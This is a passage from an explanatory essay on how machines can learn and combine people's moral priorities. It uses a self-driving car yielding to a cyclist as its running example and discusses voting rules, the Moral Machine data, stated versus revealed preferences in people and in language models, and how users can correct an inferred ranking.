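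Alternatively, the person may have no settled ranking to recover. *Moral Preference Reversals* (*Cognition*, 2024) found across five studies that moral judgments can fully reverse depending on the task people are given. The reversals also occurred when the same people did both tasks, and people who trust their intuition more were more prone to them. The paper concludes that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment, in response to the context and the task.

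Averaging can't remove an inconsistency that depends on the question format. Suppose a driver ranks clearance above the line whenever she compares two clips, but the line above clearance whenever she rates clips one at a time. More answers in either format would make that format's ranking more certain. A learner that pooled the answers would get a ranking that depended on how many questions of each type it had asked. Both kidney studies repeated questions in a single format, which can't detect this problem.

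The two readings also differ on people whose models become simpler with practice. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may be tired and taking shortcuts, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or working out what they think as they go, which would favor their later ones. Choices alone rarely show which is happening, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

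Boerstler and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that some people who change their answers are indifferent between the two patients. These people have a settled view, and either answer is acceptable to them.

In the kidney studies, people were fairly consistent in easy cases and much less so in close ones. This could mean that their priorities are stable but their answers are noisy, or that their priorities are only partly settled. A rulebook can represent partly settled priorities by leaving a pair of norms unranked. A cautious learner would do this whenever a person's answers remain split after it has accounted for amounts and context, because ranking the norms would turn a near-even split into a firm priority.

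## Can different people's priorities be combined into one ranking?

Two people can resolve the same conflict between norms differently even if each is perfectly consistent. A car that learns from both still needs a single way of driving, so its designers must decide how to combine the two people's priorities. If they don't, the learning algorithm combines them by default.

### Treating a crowd as one person

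Suppose half of all drivers cross the line for four seconds if waiting behind the cyclist would take more than 30 seconds, and the other half only if it would take more than five minutes. A learner fits one logistic choice model to everyone's choices, with delays spread evenly between zero and five and a half minutes. The fitted model switches from waiting to crossing at two minutes and 45 seconds, although no driver switches there. It also treats the difference between the two groups as randomness in each driver's choices, although every driver is consistent.

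Kasenberg and Scheutz's method works even less well on behavior pooled from many people. It ignores how often each action occurs, so one driver who crosses would count as much as 999 who wait.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's input, such as who is choosing. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' preferences. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about it and the other 20% gain 20 units, the average user gains 3.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favor answers that omit the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

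If one driver's choices are noisy, how often she picks each option shows how much better she thinks one is than the other, but the same shares from a crowd may show only how many people prefer each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons from a mixed population aren't enough to determine which option is better on average.

### When majorities form a cycle

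People could instead vote on the order of each pair of norms. Suppose three equal groups rank the cyclist norms as follows:

- C, L, P
- L, P, C
- P, C, L

Two-thirds of people rank clearance above the line, two-thirds rank the line above progress, and two-thirds rank progress above clearance. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no single ranking agrees with all three majorities.

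If the car can wait, cross or pass close, a majority prefers waiting to crossing, crossing to passing close, and passing close to waiting. Each option therefore loses a vote to one of the others. If a designer had the car compare two options and then compare the winner with the third, the third would always win, so the order of the comparisons would decide what the car does.

### Kemeny and Borda

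The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counted over all people and all pairs of norms. In the cycle, each group's own ranking has four disagreements for every three people, and the other three rankings have five. The rule therefore narrows the six possible rankings to three but leaves those three tied.

The Kemeny method can produce a single ranking if the groups differ in size. With 40% of people in the first group and 30% in each of the others, the majorities are 70% for C over L, 70% for L over P and 60% for P over C. The Kemeny ranking is then C, L, P, which overrules only the smallest majority, the 60% for P over C.

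As with one person's contradictory choices, finding the ranking with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard in general but manageable for short lists of norms.

The Borda count gives each norm points for its position in each person's ranking, with none for last place, one for the next place up, and so on. Equivalently, it orders norms by the average share of people who prefer them to each of the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one logistic model to pooled comparisons produces the same order, provided that every option can take any score and the learner sees all pairs equally often. Let $u(a)$ be the fitted score of option $a$ and $p(a,b)$ the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the best fit,

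$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The right side is the Borda count, up to a constant factor. The left side is the expected number of comparisons that $a$ wins under the model, which is larger for options with higher scores. Ranking the options by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

Borda and Kemeny can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose 60% of people rank the norms C, L, P and 40% rank them L, P, C.

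| Norm | Preferred to the other two norms by | Average |
|---|---|---|
| C | 60% (over L), 60% (over P) | 60% |
| L | 40% (over C), 100% (over P) | 70% |
| P | 40% (over C), 0% (over L) | 20% |

The Kemeny method gives the majority's ranking, C, L, P, while the Borda count puts L first. A logistic model fitted to these votes predicts that 58% of people would put the line above clearance, but 60% actually put clearance above the line. A car that followed the model's ranking would pass too close to the cyclist rather than cross the line.

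The combined ranking also depends on which other norms are on the list. If the designer removes progress, clearance beats the line by 60% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind. If the designer instead splits progress into two nearly identical norms, the line's average rises to 80% while clearance stays at 60%. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reweighting the logistic model's loss can make it robust to such duplicates.

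### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can avoid all these problems. His theorem concerns methods that turn every possible combination of people's rankings into one complete ranking. With at least two people and three norms, no such method meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one norm above another, so does the result.
- The order of two norms in the result depends only on how people rank those two.
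- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Kemeny and Borda both fail the second condition. Majority voting on each pair meets all three but doesn't always produce a ranking.

There are several ways to avoid the theorem's result. One is that people may not hold every possible ranking. If nobody ranks clearance last, for example, the majorities can't form a cycle. In the cycle above, a majority put P over C. If none of them rank C last, they must all hold the ranking P, C, L, so a majority would also put P over L, which breaks the cycle. The opposite cycle fails for the same reason.

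Another option is to accept an incomplete ranking. A rulebook could include only the priorities that everyone shares and leave the other pairs unranked. This meets Arrow's three conditions, but a single dissenter leaves a pair unranked, so a large population might share almost no priorities.

The theorem also covers only methods that use rankings alone. Weights contain more information, but combining them requires a way to compare how strongly different people care.

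### Averaging weights: the Moral Machine

The largest attempt to combine people's weights used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom an automated car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. The comparisons described each outcome by features such as the number of people of each type, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers fitted a separate set of weights for each person, using a model like the logistic one but with normally distributed noise. They then averaged the weights so the car could choose the outcome with the highest average score in a split second.

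Averaging people's weights never overrules a unanimous preference, because if one outcome scores higher under everyone's weights, it also scores higher under the average. Removing an irrelevant option also can't change the result, since each outcome's score doesn't depend on the alternatives.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, once a single model of this kind represents everyone, Borda and many other common voting rules can all select the same outcome. The choice of voting rule seems unimportant only because the averaging has already settled the disagreement. A single model gives each outcome one score and treats everything else as noise, so it can't contain a majority cycle even if the population's preferences do.

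To test the averaging, the researchers compared its choices with those of a Borda vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore closely approximates that vote, but this doesn't show that the individual models were accurate. Each person had made only about 14 comparisons, too few to determine the weights of 23 features. In simulations with ten features, the method found the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per person and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues report that later work improved predictions by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution.

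Averaging also gives more influence to people with larger weights. Suppose two people prefer crossing to waiting by one point each, and a third prefers waiting by three points. The average favors waiting. The third person's larger weight may mean that they care more, or only that they answer more consistently, because the model fits larger weights to more consistent answers.

A worldwide average also hides regional differences. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing younger people was weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two.

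### When a fitted model overrules everyone

Unlike averaging people's weights, fitting one set of weights to their pooled comparisons can reverse a preference that everyone shares. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the logistic model and many similar ones.

Their example has six options in three pairs of near-duplicates. A majority and a minority disagree about 14 of the 15 comparisons and agree only about which option is better within one of the pairs. The 14 disputed comparisons largely determine the fitted weights, which put the two options in that pair in the wrong order. Correcting the order would hardly improve the fit, because two nearly identical options have nearly identical scores. The example uses negative weights, but adding one more norm makes it work with non-negative ones.

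Ge and colleagues propose an alternative that counts how many other options each option beats by majority vote. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the option with the most wins among those that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference. A computer can do this efficiently, but two towns that produce the same ranking separately could produce a different one when their votes are combined. A version of Kemeny restricted to rankings that weights can produce avoids this problem, but it can overrule a unanimous preference.

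These results show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that overrules unanimous preferences and majority rankings less often than the logistic fit. The algorithm works on real data and on data with majority cycles, but making it efficient for large numbers of options remains an open problem.

### Combining choices instead of rankings

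So far, we have combined people's priorities and had the car choose a maneuver based on the result. The designer could instead ask people to vote directly on the maneuvers. The two approaches can give different answers, even without a cycle.

Ge and colleagues give an example in which no weights can produce the majority's ranking. A simpler one has four maneuvers with the following violation scores:

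| Maneuver | P | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps P | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Keeps C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Keeps L | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Three people each give a different norm a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0.1. Each person's favorite maneuver is the one that keeps their main norm, with a penalty of 0.8. The compromise is everyone's second choice, with a penalty of 3.6, and the other two maneuvers have penalties of 4.4 each. The compromise therefore beats every other maneuver by two votes to one in a head-to-head vote.

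No ranking or weighting of the norms makes the compromise the best choice. Under a ranking, the maneuver that keeps the top norm always beats it. With weights that add up to one, the compromise always has a penalty of 3. At least one norm then has a weight of a third or more, and the maneuver that keeps that norm has a penalty of at most 2.67.

A ranking fitted to pooled judgments of driving clips could therefore make mistakes even if every annotator followed their own ranking perfectly. A car could avoid those mistakes by following the votes, but only for maneuvers that people have voted on. In a new situation, it would need some rule for extending the votes, and a rule based on fixed weights or a ranking would bring the mistakes back.

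### Keeping groups apart

A learner can also preserve the disagreement. According to Kasenberg and Scheutz, Babes and colleagues (2011) grouped demonstrations into clusters and inferred a separate reward function for each. Their expectation-maximization algorithm repeatedly estimates how likely each demonstration is to belong to each cluster, then refits each cluster's reward function, giving more influence to the demonstrations more likely to belong to it. The same procedure could find separate norm weights for each cluster.

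Suppose there are two equally large clusters of drivers, and in a given conflict, drivers in the first cross the line 73% of the time and drivers in the second 27%. After one crossing, a driver has a 73% chance of belonging to the first cluster. After four crossings and one wait, the chance is 95%. Being this confident requires observing several conflicts per driver, which may take a long time. The learner should assign all of a driver's demonstrations to clusters together. Otherwise, it could put her waits in one cluster and her crossings in the other.

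Clustering people by their priorities shows how they disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. A self-driving car could use the weights of its passenger's cluster, but then how it treated a cyclist would depend on who had hired it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead learn a distribution of scores for each option. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A standard model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model that learned distributions did so for 32.1% when it ranked responses in the ordinary way, but for 13.4% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their distributions. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was then 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

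A car could similarly avoid maneuvers that a sizable minority considers terrible. But a separate distribution for each norm doesn't show who disagrees with whom. In the majority cycle, each norm is first for a third of people, second for a third and last for a third, so all three distributions look the same. A distribution over whole rankings would show the three groups. With more than a few norms, there are too many possible rankings to give each a probability, so storing a sample of individual people's rankings or weights is more practical.

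### Kidneys and location sharing

Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a study by Freedman and colleagues on kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient and used the answers to give each type a weight. If 90% of people would choose a young patient over an old one, the young patient's weight is nine times the old patient's.

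The weights only break ties between plans that match the greatest possible number of patients. Noothigattu and colleagues still object that a 90% preference doesn't make helping the young patient nine times as valuable. Suppose one plan helps a young patient and two old ones, for a total of 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, and another helps three patients with weights of 3, for 9. The first plan wins because 90% of people agreed on one comparison, though each might have thought it a close call.

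In *Automatic Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Supportive Technology Based on User Values*, Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues (2018) studied which information about people is useful to pool, in the setting of an app that lets families share their locations. A father might ask his daughter to share her location when she is at the park, but not between 3 and 5 p.m., when he has a meeting. If she arrives at the park at 4 p.m., the app can't follow both requests.

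In the study, 396 adults played the role of a parent or an eight-year-old child and created requests that led to 1,067 conflicts. They used a pie chart to show how much they cared about friendship, privacy, safety, independence and responsibility, and another to show how much each request supported these values. For each conflict, they then said which request they would rather keep.

| Information used, besides the participant's identity | Preferences predicted correctly |
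|---|---|
| Which request came later | 68.4% |
| The same, plus values | 75.1% |
| The same, plus whether each request required or forbade sharing | 77.6% |
| All of these | 77.9% |

Personal values helped predict people's preferences, but they added little once the model included which request forbade sharing. People usually preferred the later request and the one that required sharing. The type of request may already carry some information about values, since a request to share often promotes safety.

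Kayal and colleagues also replaced each person's view of which values a request supported with the average view. Predictions were no worse, because participants largely agreed. The researchers kept each person's own ranking of the values, so the result doesn't show that averaging priorities would work as well. It suggests that a system could ask a crowd which values each norm supports and ask each user only how important those values are to them. However, the participants were acting out invented situations, and real families might decide differently.

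### Should anyone average priorities at all?

The best argument for averaging is that it cancels out mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues cite a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues that a system combining many people's moral views might be morally better than any one person. Ge and colleagues reply that this assumes people are making noisy estimates of one correct answer, and that people may instead have legitimately different values.

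Asking each person the same question several times can help show whether people disagree because they have different priorities or because they make random errors. If everyone had the same priority and made random errors 10% of the time, about 90% of people would give the same answer. If the group splits evenly while each person gives the same answer nine times out of ten, random errors can't explain the split.

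Other road users also need to predict what a car will do, which is a practical argument for a single set of priorities. But averaging people's priorities is only one way to choose that set.

One objection is that the result depends on who answers. Drivers outnumber cyclists on many roads, so a poll of road users could give clearance a low priority even though cyclists bear most of the risk. Counting strong preferences more heavily would help the cyclists, as it would have helped the low-income students. But it would also favor extremists, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn, and anyone willing to exaggerate.

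People can also manipulate methods that use only rankings. In the 60/40 example, the Borda count put L first, although the majority's ranking was C, L, P. If the majority instead reports C, P, L, the Borda ranking also becomes C, P, L. This puts clearance first, as the majority wanted, but it also puts progress above the line, although nobody believes progress should rank higher.

Some disagreements are easier to settle, such as how long a car should wait before crossing the line. Suppose three people want limits of half a minute, two minutes and five minutes, and each prefers a result closer to their own limit. The average is two and a half minutes, but it rises to seven and a half if the third person claims to want 20. The median stays at two minutes, so people gain nothing by exaggerating, and no other limit would beat the median in a majority vote. Designers could therefore use the median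 for disagreements about a single amount, though the majority's preference may not be the right one to follow.

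## Do the priorities people act on match the ones they endorse?

The priority that best explains what someone does (her revealed priority) may differ from the one she would defend on reflection (her endorsed priority). For example, drivers may all wait about the same time behind a cyclist and all think they should wait longer.

Suppose a driver crosses the line for four seconds whenever waiting would take more than a minute. Her revealed weight for a minute of delay is then four times her weight for a second over the line. If she later says a driver should wait up to three minutes before crossing, her endorsed ratio is only 1.33. A learner that watched her drive would infer the ratio of 4 instead of the one she endorses.

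The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even though they expect another option to leave them better off. Their choices therefore don't simply reveal their preferences. Sen also suggested representing moral judgments as a ranking of preference rankings, which allows for a person who acts on one set of priorities but considers another better.

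In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian drew a related distinction between the preferences that explain people's choices and those that reflect their interests. They expect the two to differ when people choose passively, when the options are complex or unfamiliar, when marketing influences the choice, and when the good and bad effects of a choice come at different times. The last condition fits the driver, who saves her minute now and may suffer for it later. But interests aren't quite the same as endorsed priorities, since she may endorse a norm that protects cyclists even when following it goes against her interests.

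### Why the two diverge

Speeding is the best-studied example. For *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 US drivers and held focus groups with 58 others. Their results illustrate several reasons for the gap.

Temptation is one reason people's actions can differ from the priorities they endorse. When drivers were asked how often they stop themselves from speeding when they would like to go faster, 47% said often or always, and the other 53% do so sometimes at most. Habit is another reason. 19% said they often or always speed because that is how they normally drive, and a habit may reflect priorities the driver had years ago or a road she no longer uses.

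Enforcement matters more than conscience to many drivers. While 79% refrain from speeding to avoid a ticket, only 35% do so because speeding isn't the right thing to do. A learner that overlooks enforcement can overestimate or underestimate how much a driver cares about a rule. Suppose a driver would wait up to one minute to avoid crossing a line. A camera is then installed that catches one crossing in ten, and she minds the fine as much as ten minutes of delay. The expected fine is as bad to her as one more minute of delay, so she now waits up to two minutes. An observer who doesn't know about the camera would conclude that the line matters twice as much to her as it does. If the camera breaks, her priorities will seem to have changed.

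People can also be wrong about what they are doing. Another survey, the *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026), found that 78% of US drivers think they drive more safely than others and 1% think they drive less safely. At most half of drivers can be safer than the median driver. Someone who underestimates her own risk can sincerely rank safety first and believe she already drives that way.

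Finally, people may apply different standards to themselves and to others. Steinbach and colleagues asked about a speed limiter that the driver can override, and found that 35% of drivers wanted one in their next car. Another 40% didn't, but wanted one in the cars of at least half of the other groups listed. Those groups included young drivers and people with serious speeding offenses, who may need a limiter more, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy. But many people overrate their own driving, which makes the double standard harder to defend.

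Part of the apparent gap comes from how people define the norm. On average, respondents thought a driver was "speeding" from 33 mph on a street with a limit of 25, and from 80 mph on a rural highway with a limit of 70. A driver who condemns speeding but does 31 on the 25 mph street breaks the law without breaking the norm she holds. A learner that considers only the legal rule would wrongly infer that she gives it low priority.

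### How many people do what they condemn?

Zhang and Steinbach's survey avoids that ambiguity by naming exact speeds. In July and August 2025, they asked 2,699 active licensed drivers how dangerous various behaviors are, whether people important to them would disapprove, and what they had done in the past 30 days.

The percentages of people who condemn a behavior and who engage in it don't directly show how many do both, but they set a minimum. If 91% of drivers call something dangerous and 38% have done it, the two groups add up to 129%, so at least 29% must belong to both.

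| Behavior | Very or extremely dangerous | Others would disapprove | Did it in past 30 days | Called it dangerous and did it (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph over the limit on a freeway | 48% | 83% | 48% | 0% |
| 10 mph over on a residential street | 61% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Running a light that had just turned red | 78% | 95% | 28% | 6% |
| Driving while struggling to stay awake | 95% | 98% | 20% | 15% |
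| Reading a text or email | 91% | 94% | 38% | 29% |

The speeding figures are weak evidence of a gap, because the drivers who speed could all be people who don't think it very dangerous. The figures for reading messages are much clearer evidence, since at least about three-quarters of the drivers who did it must consider it very or extremely dangerous.

At least 31% of drivers also sped on a freeway while expecting people important to them to disapprove, though these drivers may not share that disapproval. An older survey by the same foundation asked directly about acceptability, and 65% of drivers called speeding on residential streets completely unacceptable, while 44% admitted doing it (Claims Journal, 2015). So at least 9% of drivers, or one in five of those who sped, must have done something they considered completely unacceptable.

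People can call a behavior dangerous and still rank it above its alternative. A driver who reads a message about their sick child may think the risk was real but worth taking. To measure endorsed priorities, researchers would have to survey people about the conflict itself, for example by asking whether being ten minutes late justifies driving 15 mph over the limit.

### Do people want a car that drives like them?

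In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether people would choose their own driving if they didn't know it was theirs. Fifteen students drove a simulated route. In a later session, they rode as passengers through four of the same tasks, each driven in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that participants wouldn't recognize their own driving.

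On average, participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. On every task, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their own driving. Their preferred style correlated at 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with how they actually drove.

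This study is small, and its significance test (p = 0.012) treats about 60 ratings from 15 people as if they were independent. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on another the average choice was more aggressive than participants' own driving. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) describes a larger survey at Florida Atlantic University, in which most of the 352 respondents also preferred a less aggressive version of their own driving.

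The preference for a calmer car might reflect endorsed priorities or the discomfort of being a passenger. Basu and colleagues mention earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. The mistaken self-recognition is more troubling for learning from demonstrations, because a person who asks for a car that drives as she does may be asking for something her demonstrations don't contain.

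### Imagined choices and real ones

If behavior is a poor guide to what people endorse, a researcher might instead ask them how they would resolve dilemmas. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared people's answers to such dilemmas with their behavior. Participants first said whether they would sacrifice one person to save five in several hypothetical cases. Some then faced what they believed was a real choice between giving one mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it. The rest only imagined this choice.

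People who imagined the choice were twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse as people who thought the choice was real. People's answers to the hypothetical dilemmas predicted how they felt and thought about the decision, but not what they did to the mice.

The first result is stronger because both groups faced the same dilemma. The failure to predict is harder to interpret. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, note that Bostyn and colleagues changed the victims to mice and the harm to an electric shock. Someone can refuse to sacrifice a person but agree to sacrifice a mouse without being inconsistent. One yes-or-no choice is also a noisy measure of anyone's priorities, so even a good predictor would often be wrong.

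The study also doesn't show which answer people endorse. Participants have to predict their own behavior to answer "What would you do?" but make a judgment to answer "What should someone do?", and they could get the prediction wrong while being quite sure of the judgment.

Small changes in a question can change people's answers even when nobody has to act. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), Balagopalan and colleagues gave some people a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in an apartment building, and asked whether the dog in a photo broke it. They asked others only to describe the facts, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. The factual descriptions implied more violations than the direct judgments did. People who apply a rule may make allowances that people describing a photo have no reason to make.

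If a researcher asks viewers whether a car came close to a pedestrian and then applies a clearance rule to their answers, the resulting norm may be stricter than the one those viewers would enforce. Helou and colleagues instead asked annotators to judge which drive was "more reasonable", so their labels are closer to the priorities annotators endorse than recordings of the annotators' own driving would be.

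### What language models say and what they choose

Researchers have looked for a similar gap in language models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses the economists' terms. Stated preferences are the principles a model gives when asked general questions, and revealed preferences are the patterns in its choices in concrete scenarios. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), direct comparisons have found that the two diverge substantially.

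*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) measured the gap between AI models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values. To get the stated ranking, the researchers asked models which of two values was more important, using five wordings. To get the revealed ranking, they gave models dilemmas with two possible actions, each supported by different values. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how the method of asking affects the result, explains the scoring. Each choice counts as a win for every value behind the chosen action and a loss for every value behind the other. Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, turn the wins and losses from 3,000 dilemmas into a ranking.

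The rank correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 reversed ones. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices. With only 16 values, however, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.318 about 23% of the time. The result is good evidence that the stated ranking predicts little about the revealed one, but not that the two are reversed.

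The scoring could also explain some of the gap, because a choice between actions doesn't show which of the values behind the chosen action decided it. Privacy could rank first because it often appears on the same side as a value that matters more. A general question also doesn't specify how much of each value is at stake, as a dilemma does. A driver who says safety matters more than punctuality doesn't contradict herself by accepting a tiny risk to avoid being an hour late.

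*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard questionnaire about ten values with their choices in concrete conflicts. Averaged over the values, 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the more common direction. If each model had shifted up or down at random, the average would have been about 6.2, so the excess is modest, but all ten models moved the same way on tradition and on benevolence. A shared shift suggests that moving from general questions to conflicts has a systematic effect. The evidence is weaker than it would be from ten independent people, because models often learn from similar text.

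All these "revealed" preferences are answers to written scenarios, like the responses about imagined mice in Bostyn and colleagues' study. A model that protects privacy in a written dilemma might still disclose a user's address while carrying out a task, and only records of such tasks would show this.

### Which priorities should a machine learn?

One view is that behavior is better evidence of people's priorities than what they say, because acting on a priority requires giving something up and professing one does not. Behavior can also be more consistent. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* reports that, for both AI models tested, revealed rankings varied less across contexts than stated rankings did across wordings, and concludes that revealed rankings are more reliable.

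Consistency is a poor reason to trust behavior, since habits are consistent too. A car that learned from recordings of drivers would learn that reading a message is worth a few seconds of inattention, although nearly everyone considers this dangerous. Those who favor learning from behavior can reply that a learner should use only choices people make under good conditions. Beshears and colleagues suggest giving more attention to active decisions and to choices by people with long experience. This excludes a lot of bad evidence, but someone has to decide which conditions are good, because a learner can't infer that from the recordings.

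Others treat reflection as the better authority. On this view, if a driver reads messages at the wheel and wishes she didn't, the designer should follow that wish regardless of what she does. But reflective answers can depend on how the question is put. *Moral Preference Reversals* found complete reversals between tasks, and many of Basu and colleagues' participants couldn't recognize the driving they were supposed to be reflecting on. The best reply is that an endorsed priority doesn't have to match behavior, because it isn't a prediction, and that better procedures can remove the other problems. A driver could answer in several formats and see what each answer would lead to on the road. If her priorities stay the same throughout, they deserve more weight than a quick answer, but if they change, she may have no settled priority to find.

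Both positions let the demonstrator decide, which is reasonable when she bears the consequences but much less so when someone else, such as a cyclist, does. This supports a third position, that a machine should learn from people only within limits set by law or by experts.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving set such limits in 2017. Its rules forbid a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition, but they allow that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Moral Machine respondents weighed personal features, and many preferred to spare the young. The German rules prohibit cars from acting on that preference, however many people share it.

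A designer can't always enforce such a limit by hiding the forbidden feature from the learner. Suppose respondents care only about age, and the learner is given height but not age. It will put weight on height, because children are shorter, and the car will still favor children. If the learner is given both features, it can attribute the preference to age, and the designer can then set the weight on age to zero. Safe preference learning enforces a different kind of limit, under which no weights can rank an unlawful drive above a lawful one.

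Critics of fixed limits can point out that experts make mistakes too, as they did in the rulebook for the driving clips. Limits are also least helpful when norms truly conflict. The German commission itself held that a decision between one human life and another depends on the situation and can't be clearly standardized.

These objections are stronger against detailed limits than against limits in general. A short list of prohibitions that can be revised in public leaves most trade-offs to be learned. People can see such a list, and can contest it more easily than a weight that a learner inferred from millions of drives. Deciding what belongs on the list is the harder problem, and neither behavior nor a survey can settle that for the people who write it.

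### Letting people correct an inferred ranking

A designer can also combine behavior and reflection by inferring a ranking, showing it to the demonstrator and letting her change it. Numbers such as a ratio of 4 would mean little to most people, so the system should translate them into cases, such as "The car will cross the line if waiting would take more than a minute." The driver from the start of this section could then change one minute to three.

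Even this simple correction is ambiguous. Suppose her inferred weights are 2 per minute of delay, 0.5 per second over the line and 5 per missing meter of clearance. The system can produce a three-minute limit by lowering the weight on delay or by raising the weight on time over the line.

| Weights after the correction | Wait three minutes | Cross for four seconds | Pass 0.8 meters too close |
|---|---|---|---|
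| Delay lowered to 0.67 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Line raised to 1.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

In the first version, the car waits up to three minutes and then crosses the line, as she asked. In the second, it squeezes past the cyclist after two minutes, because passing too close now carries a smaller penalty than crossing the line. Her correction was only about delay and crossing the line, but it also changed how much room the car gives the cyclist. The system should therefore recompute its other choices after every correction and show her any that changed.

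People could also correct a machine by stating norms directly. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives formal rules for combining a person's later statements with earlier ones. If she first says "never cross the line" and later "you may cross it to pass a cyclist", the second statement creates an exception. If she then repeats the first, the exception disappears. When the machine assumes that anything not permitted is forbidden, a narrow prohibition limits a broad permission, whichever came first. So "you may share my medical records" doesn't cancel an earlier request not to tell her husband about her prescriptions.

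The researchers prove that these rules never make the same action both permitted and forbidden. But their system treats an obligation as a mere permission, so it can't weigh two of the driver's obligations against each other. It uses the order and scope of her statements, which don't show how many minutes of delay would justify a crossing.

Many participants in Basu and colleagues' study didn't recognize their own driving when they experienced it, so a driver may reject an accurate account of her priorities because it doesn't match her picture of herself. Her correction could then express what she endorses, or only what she believes she already does. To tell which, the system could show her recordings of her past crossings before asking for a correction. If she says "I didn't realize I did that" and still wants a limit of three minutes, the new limit is a priority she endorses. She could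 then ride with the old and new settings without knowing which is which, as the study's participants did, to find out whether she still prefers the one she asked for.
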